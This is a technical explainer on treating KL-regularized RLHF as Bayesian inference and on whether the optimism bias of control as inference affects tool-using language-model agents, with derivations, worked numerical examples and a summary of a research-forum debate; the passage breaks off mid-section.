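# Does treating KL-regularized alignment as Bayesian conditioning import optimism bias into agents?

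## What does it mean to read KL-regularized training as Bayesian conditioning?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including offensive or false text. To turn it into an assistant, developers add a second stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers roughly as people would. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher scores, called rewards. In mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, a pass/fail check often replaces the learned scorer.

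RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this penalty makes RLHF a form of Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the aligned model is the belief after updating. Control theory and robotics already had a version of this idea called "control as inference", which Sergey Levine set out in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). That version has a known flaw. When the environment is random, an agent that plans by conditioning on success can end up counting on good luck. Language models now search the web, run code and wait for results they do not control, so it matters whether the Bayesian view of RLHF has the same flaw.

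### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action given the history so far. A language model is a policy already, with tokens as its actions. Fix a prompt, and write x for a complete answer, r(x) for its reward, π0 for the base model and π for the policy in training. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π0)

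The first term is the average reward of the answers π produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if π can produce an answer that π0 cannot. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model, so the reward dominates when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the mid-2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

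The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the proof takes three steps. First, define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's base probability by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescaling so that everything sums to one:

q(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(q(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Third, put that expression into J. The terms in π0 cancel, leaving

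J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖q)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to shrink the divergence between π and q. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and q are identical, so q is the unique optimum and the best attainable score is β log Z. This score is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, known as the log-mean-exp of the reward. It exceeds the average reward under that model whenever rewards vary. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula for q by setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

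Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form and the base model has three possible replies. The last three columns give the optimum q for three settings of β.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | q at β = 10 | q at β = 1 | q at β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brush-off | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Terse but correct | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Clear and complete | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

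At β = 1 the unscaled weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to Z = 2.15. The unchanged base model has no KL penalty, so its score J is its average reward, 0.5. Always giving the clear reply earns a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, so it scores −0.30, which is worse than no training. The optimum has an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, so it scores about 0.77, which equals log Z, as it must.

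### Prior, evidence, posterior

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). The formula for q has the same form, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. To make the correspondence literal, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes/no variable O, for "optimality", and define the probability of O = 1 given x as exp(r(x)). They require every reward to be zero or negative so that this probability cannot exceed 1. Any reward with an upper bound can meet this condition after subtracting a constant from every reward, which leaves q unchanged.

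O sometimes has a clear meaning. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then O is the event that the text is inoffensive, and q at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditional on O. A learned preference score usually can't be interpreted this way, and nobody observes O. This is presumably why Fan prefers the terms "pseudo-likelihood" and "Gibbs posterior" (a distribution with the form of a Bayesian update, but with an exponentiated score in place of a real likelihood).

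The simplest case is a pass/fail reward. If a pass earns 1, *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives that the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of passing by exp(1/β). When the base model passes 10% of the time, the optimal policy passes 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.2. The optimal policy approaches the base model as β grows without limit, and as β shrinks toward zero it approaches the base model conditioned on success, which means discarding every failure and keeping the relative frequencies of the remaining outputs. Of all the policies that always pass, this limit is the closest to the base model.

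The β values people use can be very near that limit. Nathan Lambert's course on post-training gives 0.05 as the fixed β in one open training codebase (Lambert, in *Lecture 10*). With a reward of 1 for a pass, that β multiplies the odds of passing by e^20, or about 485 million, so if the base model passed once in a million tries, the posterior would pass 99.8% of the time. Dividing β by fifty has the same effect as observing the same evidence fifty times.

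For a real model nobody can compute q directly, since Z is a sum over every possible answer. Variational inference is the standard way around this kind of obstacle: choose a family of distributions one can handle, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF does exactly this. Start from the log-probability of the evidence, log p(O=1) = log Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)), and multiply and divide each term by π(x). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

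log p(O=1) ≥ E_π[r(x)] − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is also the RLHF objective with β = 1, and the objective for any other β takes the same form once the rewards are divided by β. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖q). Since the left-hand side does not depend on π, raising the bound shrinks this gap and moves the policy toward the posterior, without requiring the value of Z.

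### What Korbak and colleagues drew from this

They started from a failure they call distribution collapse. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie. Better exploration would not help, because the problem is the optimum itself. In an experiment that Khalifa and colleagues published in 2021, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Infinitely many sentences qualify and a second mention earns nothing extra, yet the model's texts ended up with very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible.

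On the Bayesian account, the KL penalty needs no separate justification, because it turns reward maximization into approximating a sensible target. Korbak and colleagues support this with what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence to minimize, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They attribute the success to minimizing the divergence, and even suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

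The mathematics supports the first part of this better than the claim that the penalty keeps outputs diverse. When β is small, q itself can put almost all its probability on one answer, as the last column of the table shows. Two answers with the same reward also keep exactly the probability ratio they had under the base model, so if the base model preferred one correct solution to another by a hundred to one, the posterior does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds more generally that the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated under common settings. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

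The paper's most useful contribution is probably its distinction between modelling and inference. Modelling means defining the distribution one wants, and inference means sampling from it or from something near it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define that distribution. For a chatbot that must never swear, one can multiply the base probability by 1 for clean texts and by 0 for the rest, which removes the swearing and keeps the proportions among clean texts the same. Either step can fail independently, since the target distribution may misstate what people want or the algorithm may never reach it. In later work, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) applied the conditioning from the start of training instead, and reports that training a model to imitate web text conditioned on alignment scores gave better alignment than the other methods compared.

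### Fitting a posterior and sampling from one

Training is one way to do the inference. It changes the model's weights until π is close to q, which takes considerable compute, but generating each answer afterwards takes little. The network may be unable to represent q exactly, and then the result depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimizes. RLHF minimizes KL(π‖q), which averages over the policy's own answers. This penalizes π heavily for producing answers that q would not, but only lightly for no longer producing good ones. Fan shows that fine-tuning on the base model's own samples, each weighted by exp(r/β), instead minimizes KL(q‖π), which heavily penalizes π for omitting answers that q would produce. Both methods lead to q if the network can represent it.

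The other way is to leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its output during generation. The simplest version is rejection sampling, in which the base model drafts an answer and a filter accepts or rejects it. The accepted answers follow q exactly if the filter accepts each draft x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the tax example at β = 1, the filter accepts every clear reply, 37% of the terse ones and 14% of the brush-offs. The accepted replies then match the proportions in the table, and each takes about three and a half drafts on average. At β = 0.25 each takes nine or ten, because the target is further from what the base model tends to write. More sophisticated sampling schemes reduce this computation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies one to tool-using agents whose weights cannot be modified.

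So a fine-tuned model and a filtered base model can have the same target posterior, but real training may not reach it. Fan cautions that the standard algorithms optimize surrogates of J, and that the equivalence holds for the target distribution without implying that any algorithm attains it. Many recent training runs also have no explicit KL penalty. Lambert reports that the makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out. In a recipe for terminal agents (models that work through a computer's command line) that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets β to zero. The identity J = β log Z − β KL(π‖q) does not describe those runs. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another paper on terminal agents, states the identity in an appendix and adds that it does not characterize the zero-KL objective used in its training.

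β = 0 is also different from the limit of small β. In the limit, the base model still decides how probability divides among the successful answers. At exactly zero every policy that always succeeds is equally good, and which one comes out depends on the training algorithm and where it started.

### What the KL term is for

When Korbak posted the paper on an AI alignment forum, people who agreed on the algebra disagreed about what it means. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, liked the split between modelling and inference but thought that a model should often converge to zero entropy, meaning a single answer, because the best action is not random. If users want ten varied samples, he would put variety into the reward, and staying close to web text felt to him like "more of a hack". He saw the KL penalty as a practical way to keep the model exploring and to slow the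 policy down so that the reward model, which is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on, can keep up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the related reason that without the penalty the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, provides recent evidence that a KL penalty can help exploration. In a run without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within forty steps, and accuracy later levelled off. A second run began with β = 0.005 and reduced it in stages to zero at step 80. Its accuracy kept improving well past the checkpoint where the first run levelled off. The penalty in that setup is a temporary aid, and the objective no longer contains a prior by the end of training.

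Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, broadly disagreed with Christiano. Hubinger doubts that people will ever be able to give good feedback on something like "actually say the truth", and would rather have a model that predicts the world. For such a model, the base distribution is the valuable part, and feedback should only select a particular conditional of it. The KL penalty permits that reading. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain that having no penalty amounts to an infinitely strong update and a strong penalty to a modest one, and that developers could make the evidence meaningful by setting the reward to the log of a probability that a human has estimated. They are less sure that this reading holds in practice. Models lose variety after RLHF in ways the theoretical limit does not predict, and developers often replace the explicit penalty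 with early stopping, for which Hubinger and colleagues do not believe the formal result holds. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* goes further and questions whether staying close to a purely predictive base model is a dependable safeguard.

Korbak's own answer to Christiano is closer to Hubinger's view. Korbak argues that a good Bayesian would not trust a reward model blindly, and that web text may already roughly match human preferences, in which case the reward model only has to be right about text that resembles web text.

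The disagreement affects how much an optimism bias would matter. Someone who wants the trained model to be a faithful conditional of the base model has to care about everything the conditioning changes. On Christiano's view, the penalty mostly limits how far training moves the model from the base model, so a flaw in the posterior matters only if training actually moves the model toward it.

### When the model acts

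One commenter asked whether the argument would still hold if the model interacted with an outside system during fine-tuning, such as a search engine or an API (an interface for calling other programs). The best policy would then no longer amount to generating the right distribution of outputs, because it would also depend on observations from outside. The commenter thought that in such cases one does want an optimal policy rather than a generative model.

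Korbak called this a good point, and replied that a policy in the interactive case is a collection of distributions over actions, one for each state the agent might be in, and that each could collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably what one wants there. That left "a philosophical difference" over whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. Closeness to the base model may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker, but may be worth having for its own sake in a conversational oracle. The commenter was not persuaded, and suspected that the KL term is there because it helps optimization.

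Both were arguing about the spread of the agent's actions, and neither discussed what conditioning does to the search results. When x is a text the model wrote alone, every factor in π0(x) comes from the model. In an agent's run, x becomes the trajectory, the whole record of prompt, model tokens and tool results, and some of the factors in its probability come from the search engine.

Korbak addressed optimism bias in a separate comment, replying to someone who wanted to turn a distribution over whole trajectories into step-by-step distributions over actions. That person proposed scoring an action by the expected exponentiated total reward that follows it. Korbak pointed out that the exponential works like a soft maximum, and that this maximum is taken "also over environment dynamics, not only over policy". This makes the agent optimistic, because it in effect assumes that the best next state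 will always occur, however unlikely it is. Korbak added that the rest of Levine's tutorial deals with this problem.

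## Where does the optimism bias in control as inference come from?

Korbak attributes the optimism bias to a soft maximum taken over the environment as well as the policy. One line of the short derivation behind that soft maximum causes the bias.

### The graphical model

Control as inference describes a task as a chain of states and actions. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to its next state with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). These transition probabilities are the dynamics. They are deterministic if every action has only one possible result, and stochastic otherwise. Levine's tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes/no variable O_t to each step, a step-by-step version of the "optimality" variable that Korbak and colleagues used for whole answers:

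p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

Rewards in this section are in units of β unless β appears, so a reward of 3 means 3β. Levine gives all actions the same prior probability, but the formulas below use the base policy π0 as the prior, to match RLHF. The change is harmless because one can always fold a non-uniform prior into the reward.

Planning now means asking which trajectory probably occurred, given that every O_t equals 1. Bayes' rule answers:

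q(τ) = (1/Z) × p(s_1) × Π π0(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t))

This is the trajectory posterior. It has the same form as the posterior over a single answer, except that the base probability now contains factors for the environment as well as the policy, and the exponential reweights the whole product. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calls this operation exponential tilting of trajectories and contrasts it with conditioning on a plain success event.

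The tilting is harmless when the dynamics are deterministic. The environment's factors are then 1 for every possible trajectory and 0 for every impossible one, so the reward can only move probability between actions. Finding the single most probable trajectory is a valid way to plan in this case, as *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) shows, but not when the dynamics are stochastic.

### The optimistic backup

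To act, the agent needs the posterior probability of each action in its current state. A standard algorithm finds it by working backward from the last step, T. Let m(s_t, a_t) be the probability that every step from t onward is optimal, given the current state and action and assuming that later actions come from π0. Let m(s_t) be the same probability before the agent has picked an action. At the last step m(s_T, a_T) is just exp(r(s_T, a_T)). For earlier steps, two averages are enough:

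m(s_t) = Σ_a π0(a | s_t) m(s_t, a)

m(s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)) × Σ_s' p(s' | s_t, a_t) m(s')

These quantities are the "backward messages" of the graphical model. The posterior probability of an action is π0(a | s) m(s, a) / m(s).

Taking logarithms makes the result easier to compare with ordinary control. Write Q(s, a) for log m(s, a) and V(s) for log m(s). The two averages become

V(s) = log Σ_a π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

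Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s'))]

where the expectation runs over next states s' under the true dynamics. V is a soft value: the log-mean-exp of the action values under the base policy. The line for Q is a "backup", a rule that carries value from one step to the step before. Ordinary control uses the plain average instead:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

The log-mean-exp and the average are equal when only one next state is possible. When several are possible and their values differ, the log-mean-exp is larger, so the inferred Q is too high. Levine points out that a single very good outcome can dominate the log-mean-exp even if the other outcomes are likely and terrible.

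The backup takes a soft maximum over both actions and next states, but this is only appropriate for actions, because the agent chooses its actions and does not choose s'. The inference algorithm has no information about which variables the agent controls, so it sums over actions and next states in the same way, as unobserved nodes in a graph. Changing what the reward means does not help. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh et al., 2018) replaces rewards with the log-probabilities of events the user wants to happen, and arrives at the same backup with the same risk-seeking behavior under stochastic dynamics.

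### Bending chance at a price

The messages also determine what the posterior implies about the environment. Conditional on success, the probability of the next state is

p(s' | s, a, O = 1) = p(s' | s, a) × exp(V(s')) / E[exp(V(s'))]

The posterior assigns too much probability to states from which things go well and too little to states from which things go badly. If the starting state is random, the posterior shifts its distribution too.

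An identity from the previous section explains what an agent assumes when it uses the optimistic backup. There, the best attainable value of "average reward minus KL divergence from the base model" was the log-mean-exp of the reward. Put the true dynamics p in place of the base model and the value of the next state in place of the reward, and the same algebra gives

log E_p[exp(V(s'))] = max over p' of { E_p'[V(s')] − KL(p'‖p) }

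The best p' is the posterior dynamics above. An agent that follows the optimistic backup therefore values each action as if it could replace the true transition probabilities with any others it chose, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between them. Levine interprets the problem this way, with the agent controlling both its actions and the dynamics and being penalized for changing the dynamics. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) isolates the penalty as a separate term in the variational bound and calls it the state divergence.

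The penalty for making an outcome of probability p certain is only log(1/p), which is 0.69 for a coin flip and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "log cost" for choosing outcomes and give an example simplified from Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can take a safe route that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100.

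Suppose the prior over the two routes is even, and ignore discounting. The safe route gets weight e^1 = 2.72. The shortcut gets 0.5 × e^1 + 0.5 × e^−100, which is 1.36. The shortcut's posterior probability is therefore one third, although its average reward is −49.5. Changing −100 to minus a billion would make no visible difference, because e^−100 is already practically zero. The risk of the bad outcome counts against the shortcut as much as losing 0.69 in reward would, however bad that outcome is. If the shortcut also saved time worth more than 0.69, it would have a higher posterior probability than the safe route.

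Gleave and Toyer also observe that if a trajectory contains a transition of probability ε, no policy can make that trajectory occur with probability greater than ε. The trajectory posterior has no such limit, and can put nearly all its probability on that trajectory if the reward is high enough. So in a stochastic environment, the posterior is usually a distribution that no agent could produce.

### A lottery ticket

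Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the problem "optimism bias" and illustrates it with a lottery. If O = 1 is the event of winning, conditioning on it should not change anyone's belief about how the draw works. Murphy gives no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let a ticket win with probability one in a million. A win is worth 20, a losing ticket −1, and not buying 0. The base policy buys half the time. (Subtracting 20 from every reward would keep exp(r) a valid probability without changing the posterior.)

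The weight of buying is 10^−6 × e^20 + 0.999999 × e^−1, or 485.17 + 0.37 = 485.53. The weight of not buying is e^0 = 1. The posterior probability of buying is therefore 485.53/486.53, about 0.998. The posterior probability of winning given a purchase is 485.17/485.53, about 0.999.

With the true dynamics held fixed, a ticket is worth its average reward, −0.99998. Buying therefore has weight e^−0.99998 = 0.37, against 1 for not buying, so the agent buys with probability 0.27. The probability is not zero because the KL penalty keeps the policy fairly close to a base policy that buys half the time.

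| | Trajectory posterior | True dynamics held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of buying (Q) | 6.19 | −1.00 |
| Probability of buying | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| Predicted chance that a ticket wins | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| Average reward under the true odds | −1.00 | −0.27 |
| Average reward minus KL penalty, true odds | −1.68 | −0.38 |

On the last row, the base policy scores −0.50 without any inference. An agent that computed the exact posterior and acted on it would score lower.

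The value of 6.19 is close to 20 − 13.8, the prize minus the KL penalty for making the win certain. Under the posterior, buying and not buying are tied at a prize of only about 13.4, whereas an agent that goes by the average needs a prize of 999,999 to be indifferent. A prize of 20 corresponds to a pass reward of 1 at β = 0.05, the value in the training codebase that Lambert cites.

### Distorted beliefs and risky choices

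In the lottery, the agent falsely believes that the ticket will win and makes the bad choice to buy it. Either error can occur without the other.

For someone who already holds a ticket, conditioning on success still gives a 0.999 chance of winning. The forecast is absurd, but it can't affect the choice to buy a ticket, which has already been made. More generally, the posterior policy depends only on differences between the Q values of the available actions. If chance adds the same amount to every action's Q value, the agent can be badly wrong about its prospects and still choose correctly.

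An agent can also make the optimistic choice without holding the optimistic belief. Suppose an agent has the posterior's action probabilities and a perfect model of the draw. It would put the chance of winning at one in a million but still buy a ticket 998 times in a thousand. Correcting an agent's predictions therefore does not correct its policy. An observer who saw only the purchases could not tell whether the agent misjudged the odds or knew them and liked to gamble, because both explanations fit the formula log E[exp(V)] equally well.

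Optimism bias can show up as indifference to reliability as well as recklessness. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example in which an agent picks one of two actions, each with its own probability of yielding a reward of 1 rather than 0. Inference with optimality variables weights an action by the average of exp(reward), while entropy-regularized control, which keeps the dynamics fixed, weights it by exp(average reward). The paper leaves the success probabilities as symbols. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.5, with an even prior and β = 0.05, so that a success counts as 20 after dividing by β. The inference posterior still favors the better action, but picks it only 64% of the time, against 99.97% for entropy-regularized control. If an agent can assume good luck at a penalty, raising its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces that penalty by only log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59,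 whereas the average reward rises by 8 on the same scale.

The optimism bias in control as inference differs from the "optimism" that reinforcement learning theorists recommend for exploration. In exploration, an agent that does not know the dynamics adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyze such bonuses, which shrink as the agent gathers data. The bias in control as inference exists even when the agent knows the dynamics exactly, and more data does not reduce it. Kandemir and Çelikok also note that control as inference explores poorly because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

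### Holding the dynamics fixed

The usual correction keeps the trajectory posterior as the target but restricts what may approximate it. A policy π acting in the real environment produces trajectories with probability

p_π(τ) = p(s_1) × Π π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Only π can vary here. The starting state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities. Now look for the member of this family with the smallest KL(p_π‖q). Written out, the quantity to average over the policy's own trajectories is

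[log p(s_1) + Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)] − [log p(s_1) + Σ log π0(a_t | s_t) + Σ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + Σ r(s_t, a_t) − log Z]

The terms for the starting state and the dynamics are the same in both brackets, so they cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] − E[Σ log(π(a_t | s_t)/π0(a_t | s_t))] = log Z − KL(p_π‖q)

The left side is the KL-regularized objective, now summed over the steps of a run. It has no term that rewards or penalizes the agent for changing the environment, because no member of the family can change it.

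The best policy follows by working backward. At the last step the problem is the single-answer problem of the previous section, so the optimum is π0 × exp(r) after rescaling, and it achieves V(s_T) = log Σ_a π0(a | s_T) exp(r(s_T, a)). One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus whatever the next state is worth. Next states arrive with their true probabilities, so that contribution is a plain average:

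Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This is the fixed-dynamics optimum. The soft maximum over actions is still there and the one over next states has gone.

Levine first presents the correction as forbidding the agent to influence the dynamics. He concedes that this is "a bit unsatisfying" as probabilistic inference, then shows that it is a case of structured variational inference, where the approximating family has a chosen form. Here that form is a chain of states and actions whose dynamics equal the true ones. Murphy builds in this restriction from the start, as one way to avoid optimism bias.

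People usually restrict the family because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, and they want the approximation to be as close to it as possible. Here the restriction helps because it keeps the approximation away from the exact posterior, which is what we want to avoid. In the lottery, log Z is 5.49 and the best attainable score is −0.38, which leaves a divergence of 5.87 that no policy can remove. A more flexible family would close the gap by making the ticket more likely to win. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* is therefore right to say that fixing the dynamics converts inference into a different problem, KL-regularized control.

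The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(q‖p_π) is an average over trajectories drawn from the posterior q, so the π that minimizes it within the same restricted family copies the actions in those trajectories. In the lottery, nearly all of them contain a purchase and a win, so the agent again buys with probability 0.998, even though its dynamics are correct. Holding the dynamics fixed removes the risk-seeking only if the divergence is averaged over trajectories the policy itself would generate.

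### Ziebart's causal entropy

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, arrived at the same correction in a different way. An early method by Ziebart gave each demonstrated trajectory a probability proportional to exp(total reward). This is sound when the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer show that including transition probabilities to handle stochastic dynamics produces the tilted distribution above, along with its risk-seeking behavior.

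The replacement came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the principle of maximum entropy says to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the data. For an agent, the question is what to count. The entropy of a whole trajectory splits into two parts:

trajectory entropy = transition entropy + causal entropy

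Transition entropy comes from the environment's randomness. Causal entropy is the sum of the entropies of the agent's actions, each given only what the agent knows when it acts. Maximizing the sum of the two gives the agent credit for randomness it did not create. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and explains that maximizing causal entropy alone removes it, so that policies do not lead the agent to the most random parts of the environment.

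This attraction to noise is a different fault from assuming good luck, because it favors an unpredictable outcome whether the possibilities are good or bad. The lottery ticket's outcome has an entropy of only about 0.000015, so the bonus would hardly affect the decision to buy, whereas assuming good luck makes the purchase nearly certain.

The same cancellation fixes both problems. KL(p_π‖q) contains the full trajectory entropy of p_π with a minus sign, plus the average of −log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). When the approximation uses the true dynamics, that average equals the transition entropy, so it cancels the transition part of the trajectory entropy and leaves only causal entropy. With a uniform base policy, the fixed-dynamics objective is therefore average reward plus causal entropy, up to a constant. If the base policy is a language model, the per-step KL penalty replaces causal entropy.

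### How the bias depends on β

Control engineers had the optimistic formula long before anyone derived it from optimality variables. According to *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021), Jacobson introduced a form of risk-sensitive control that replaces the average cost with the log of an average exponential. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains that the sign of the risk parameter determines whether the controller guards against rare, high-cost outcomes or tolerates them. Engineers can choose either sign, but conditioning on success always produces the risk-seeking one because β is positive.

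When outcomes vary only a little compared with β, the size of the bias has a simple approximation. Restore β and let X be the value of the next state. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

E[exp(X/β)] ≈ 1 + E[X]/β + E[X²]/(2β²)

Then use log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2 and multiply by β:

β log E[exp(X/β)] ≈ E[X] + Var(X)/(2β)

*A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) states the same expansion for exponential utility. The agent receives a bonus for variance, and halving β doubles the bonus. For a fair coin flip between 0.49 and 0.51 at β = 0.05, the expansion gives a bonus of 0.0010, and the exact bonus is 0.00099.

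The approximation fails once the spread is large compared with β, and pass/fail rewards at common settings are well into that range. For a coin flip between 0 and 1 at β = 0.05, it gives a value of 3.0, which is more than the best possible outcome. The exact value is 0.965, and the true average is 0.5. In the lottery, the approximation is too low because variance poorly reflects rare, large wins. A ticket's variance is tiny, so the approximation gives a bonus of only 0.0002β, while the actual bonus is 7.2β.

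If an outcome has value v and probability p, the optimistic backup is at least v − β log(1/p) and at most the value of the best outcome. As β shrinks, the penalty β log(1/p) vanishes, so the backup approaches the value of the best outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. The fixed-dynamics backup uses the plain average over outcomes at every β, and it approaches ordinary optimal control as β shrinks.

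Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or bet on ten fair coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. At β = 1, the optimistic backup gives the bet a value of 0.002. At β = 0.05, the value rises to 1 − 0.05 × 6.93, or about 0.65, and with an even prior the posterior probability of taking the bet is about 96%. The bet becomes more likely than the sure reward when β falls below about 0.07.

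## Does the bias arise when a model only writes text?

The bias does not arise as long as the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. A model that writes without tools samples each token at random, but the policy sets those probabilities. Once the model has picked a token, that token always joins the end of the text. The environment therefore adds no randomness that could bias the trajectory posterior toward lucky outcomes, so the posterior is the same distribution as the fixed-dynamics optimum.

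Korbak and colleagues did not need this argument, because they treat a whole answer as a single choice. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the bias in control as inference comes from carrying value backward from step to step. We should therefore check that the bias does not arise between tokens.

### Appending a token

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, prove the result on the way to a method for steering a base model's output with a learned value function. The prompt is the initial state, the text so far is the current state s, and the next token is the action a. The next state s' is just s with a attached. They start from the equations for the fixed-dynamics optimum, which hold in any environment. Putting the equation for Q into the one for V, with β written out, and exponentiating gives

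exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π0(a | s) exp((r(s, a) + E[V(s')])/β)

The next line is the one that uses determinism. Only one s' can follow, so E[V(s')] is simply V(s'), and the exponential splits into two factors:

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π0(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) exp(V(s')/β)

The last factor has the same form as the left side, one token later. Replacing it with its own expansion, and repeating this until the answer ends, leaves

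V(s) = β log E_π0[exp(R/β) | s]

where R is the total reward still to come if the base model finishes the text. This is their Theorem 2.2, which they credit to earlier papers. The value of a half-written answer under the optimal policy is the log-mean-exp of the scores that the base model would get by finishing it. One could estimate it by letting the base model finish the answer many times. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same formula for partial answers.

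If the next state were random, the split would fail. The right side would contain exp(E[V(s')]/β), and replacing that with E[exp(V(s')/β)] would bring back the optimistic backup.

Multiplying the token-by-token policy's probabilities along an answer also gives the posterior over whole answers. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each token by exp((Q − V)/β). If the only reward comes at the end, Q(s, a) equals V(s') for every token except the last, so the intermediate values cancel when we multiply these factors along an answer. The product is exp(r(x)/β)/Z, the factor from the single-answer formula. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states this identity and lists deterministic transitions among its assumptions. In a random environment, the cancellation would be incomplete, and each step would leave V(s') − E[V(s')], the amount by which the environment's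 result was better than average.

The exact match also requires every token to count equally. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) and *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) define the objective with a discount factor, which makes later rewards and KL penalties count for less. If that factor is below 1, it multiplies V(s') inside the exponential and the formula no longer unrolls. This mismatch comes from discounting rather than luck, and it disappears in a variant by Do and colleagues that treats the whole episode as one action. That action includes the intermediate states, which is harmless for text because those states are only prefixes of the answer.

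### Unlikely endings that the model can choose

The log-mean-exp can give a high value to something the base model rarely does. An example from Zhou and colleagues shows why this is correct when the model itself does it. A text can go left, which always scores 0.1, or right. If it goes right, 5% of the base model's endings score 1 and the rest score 0.

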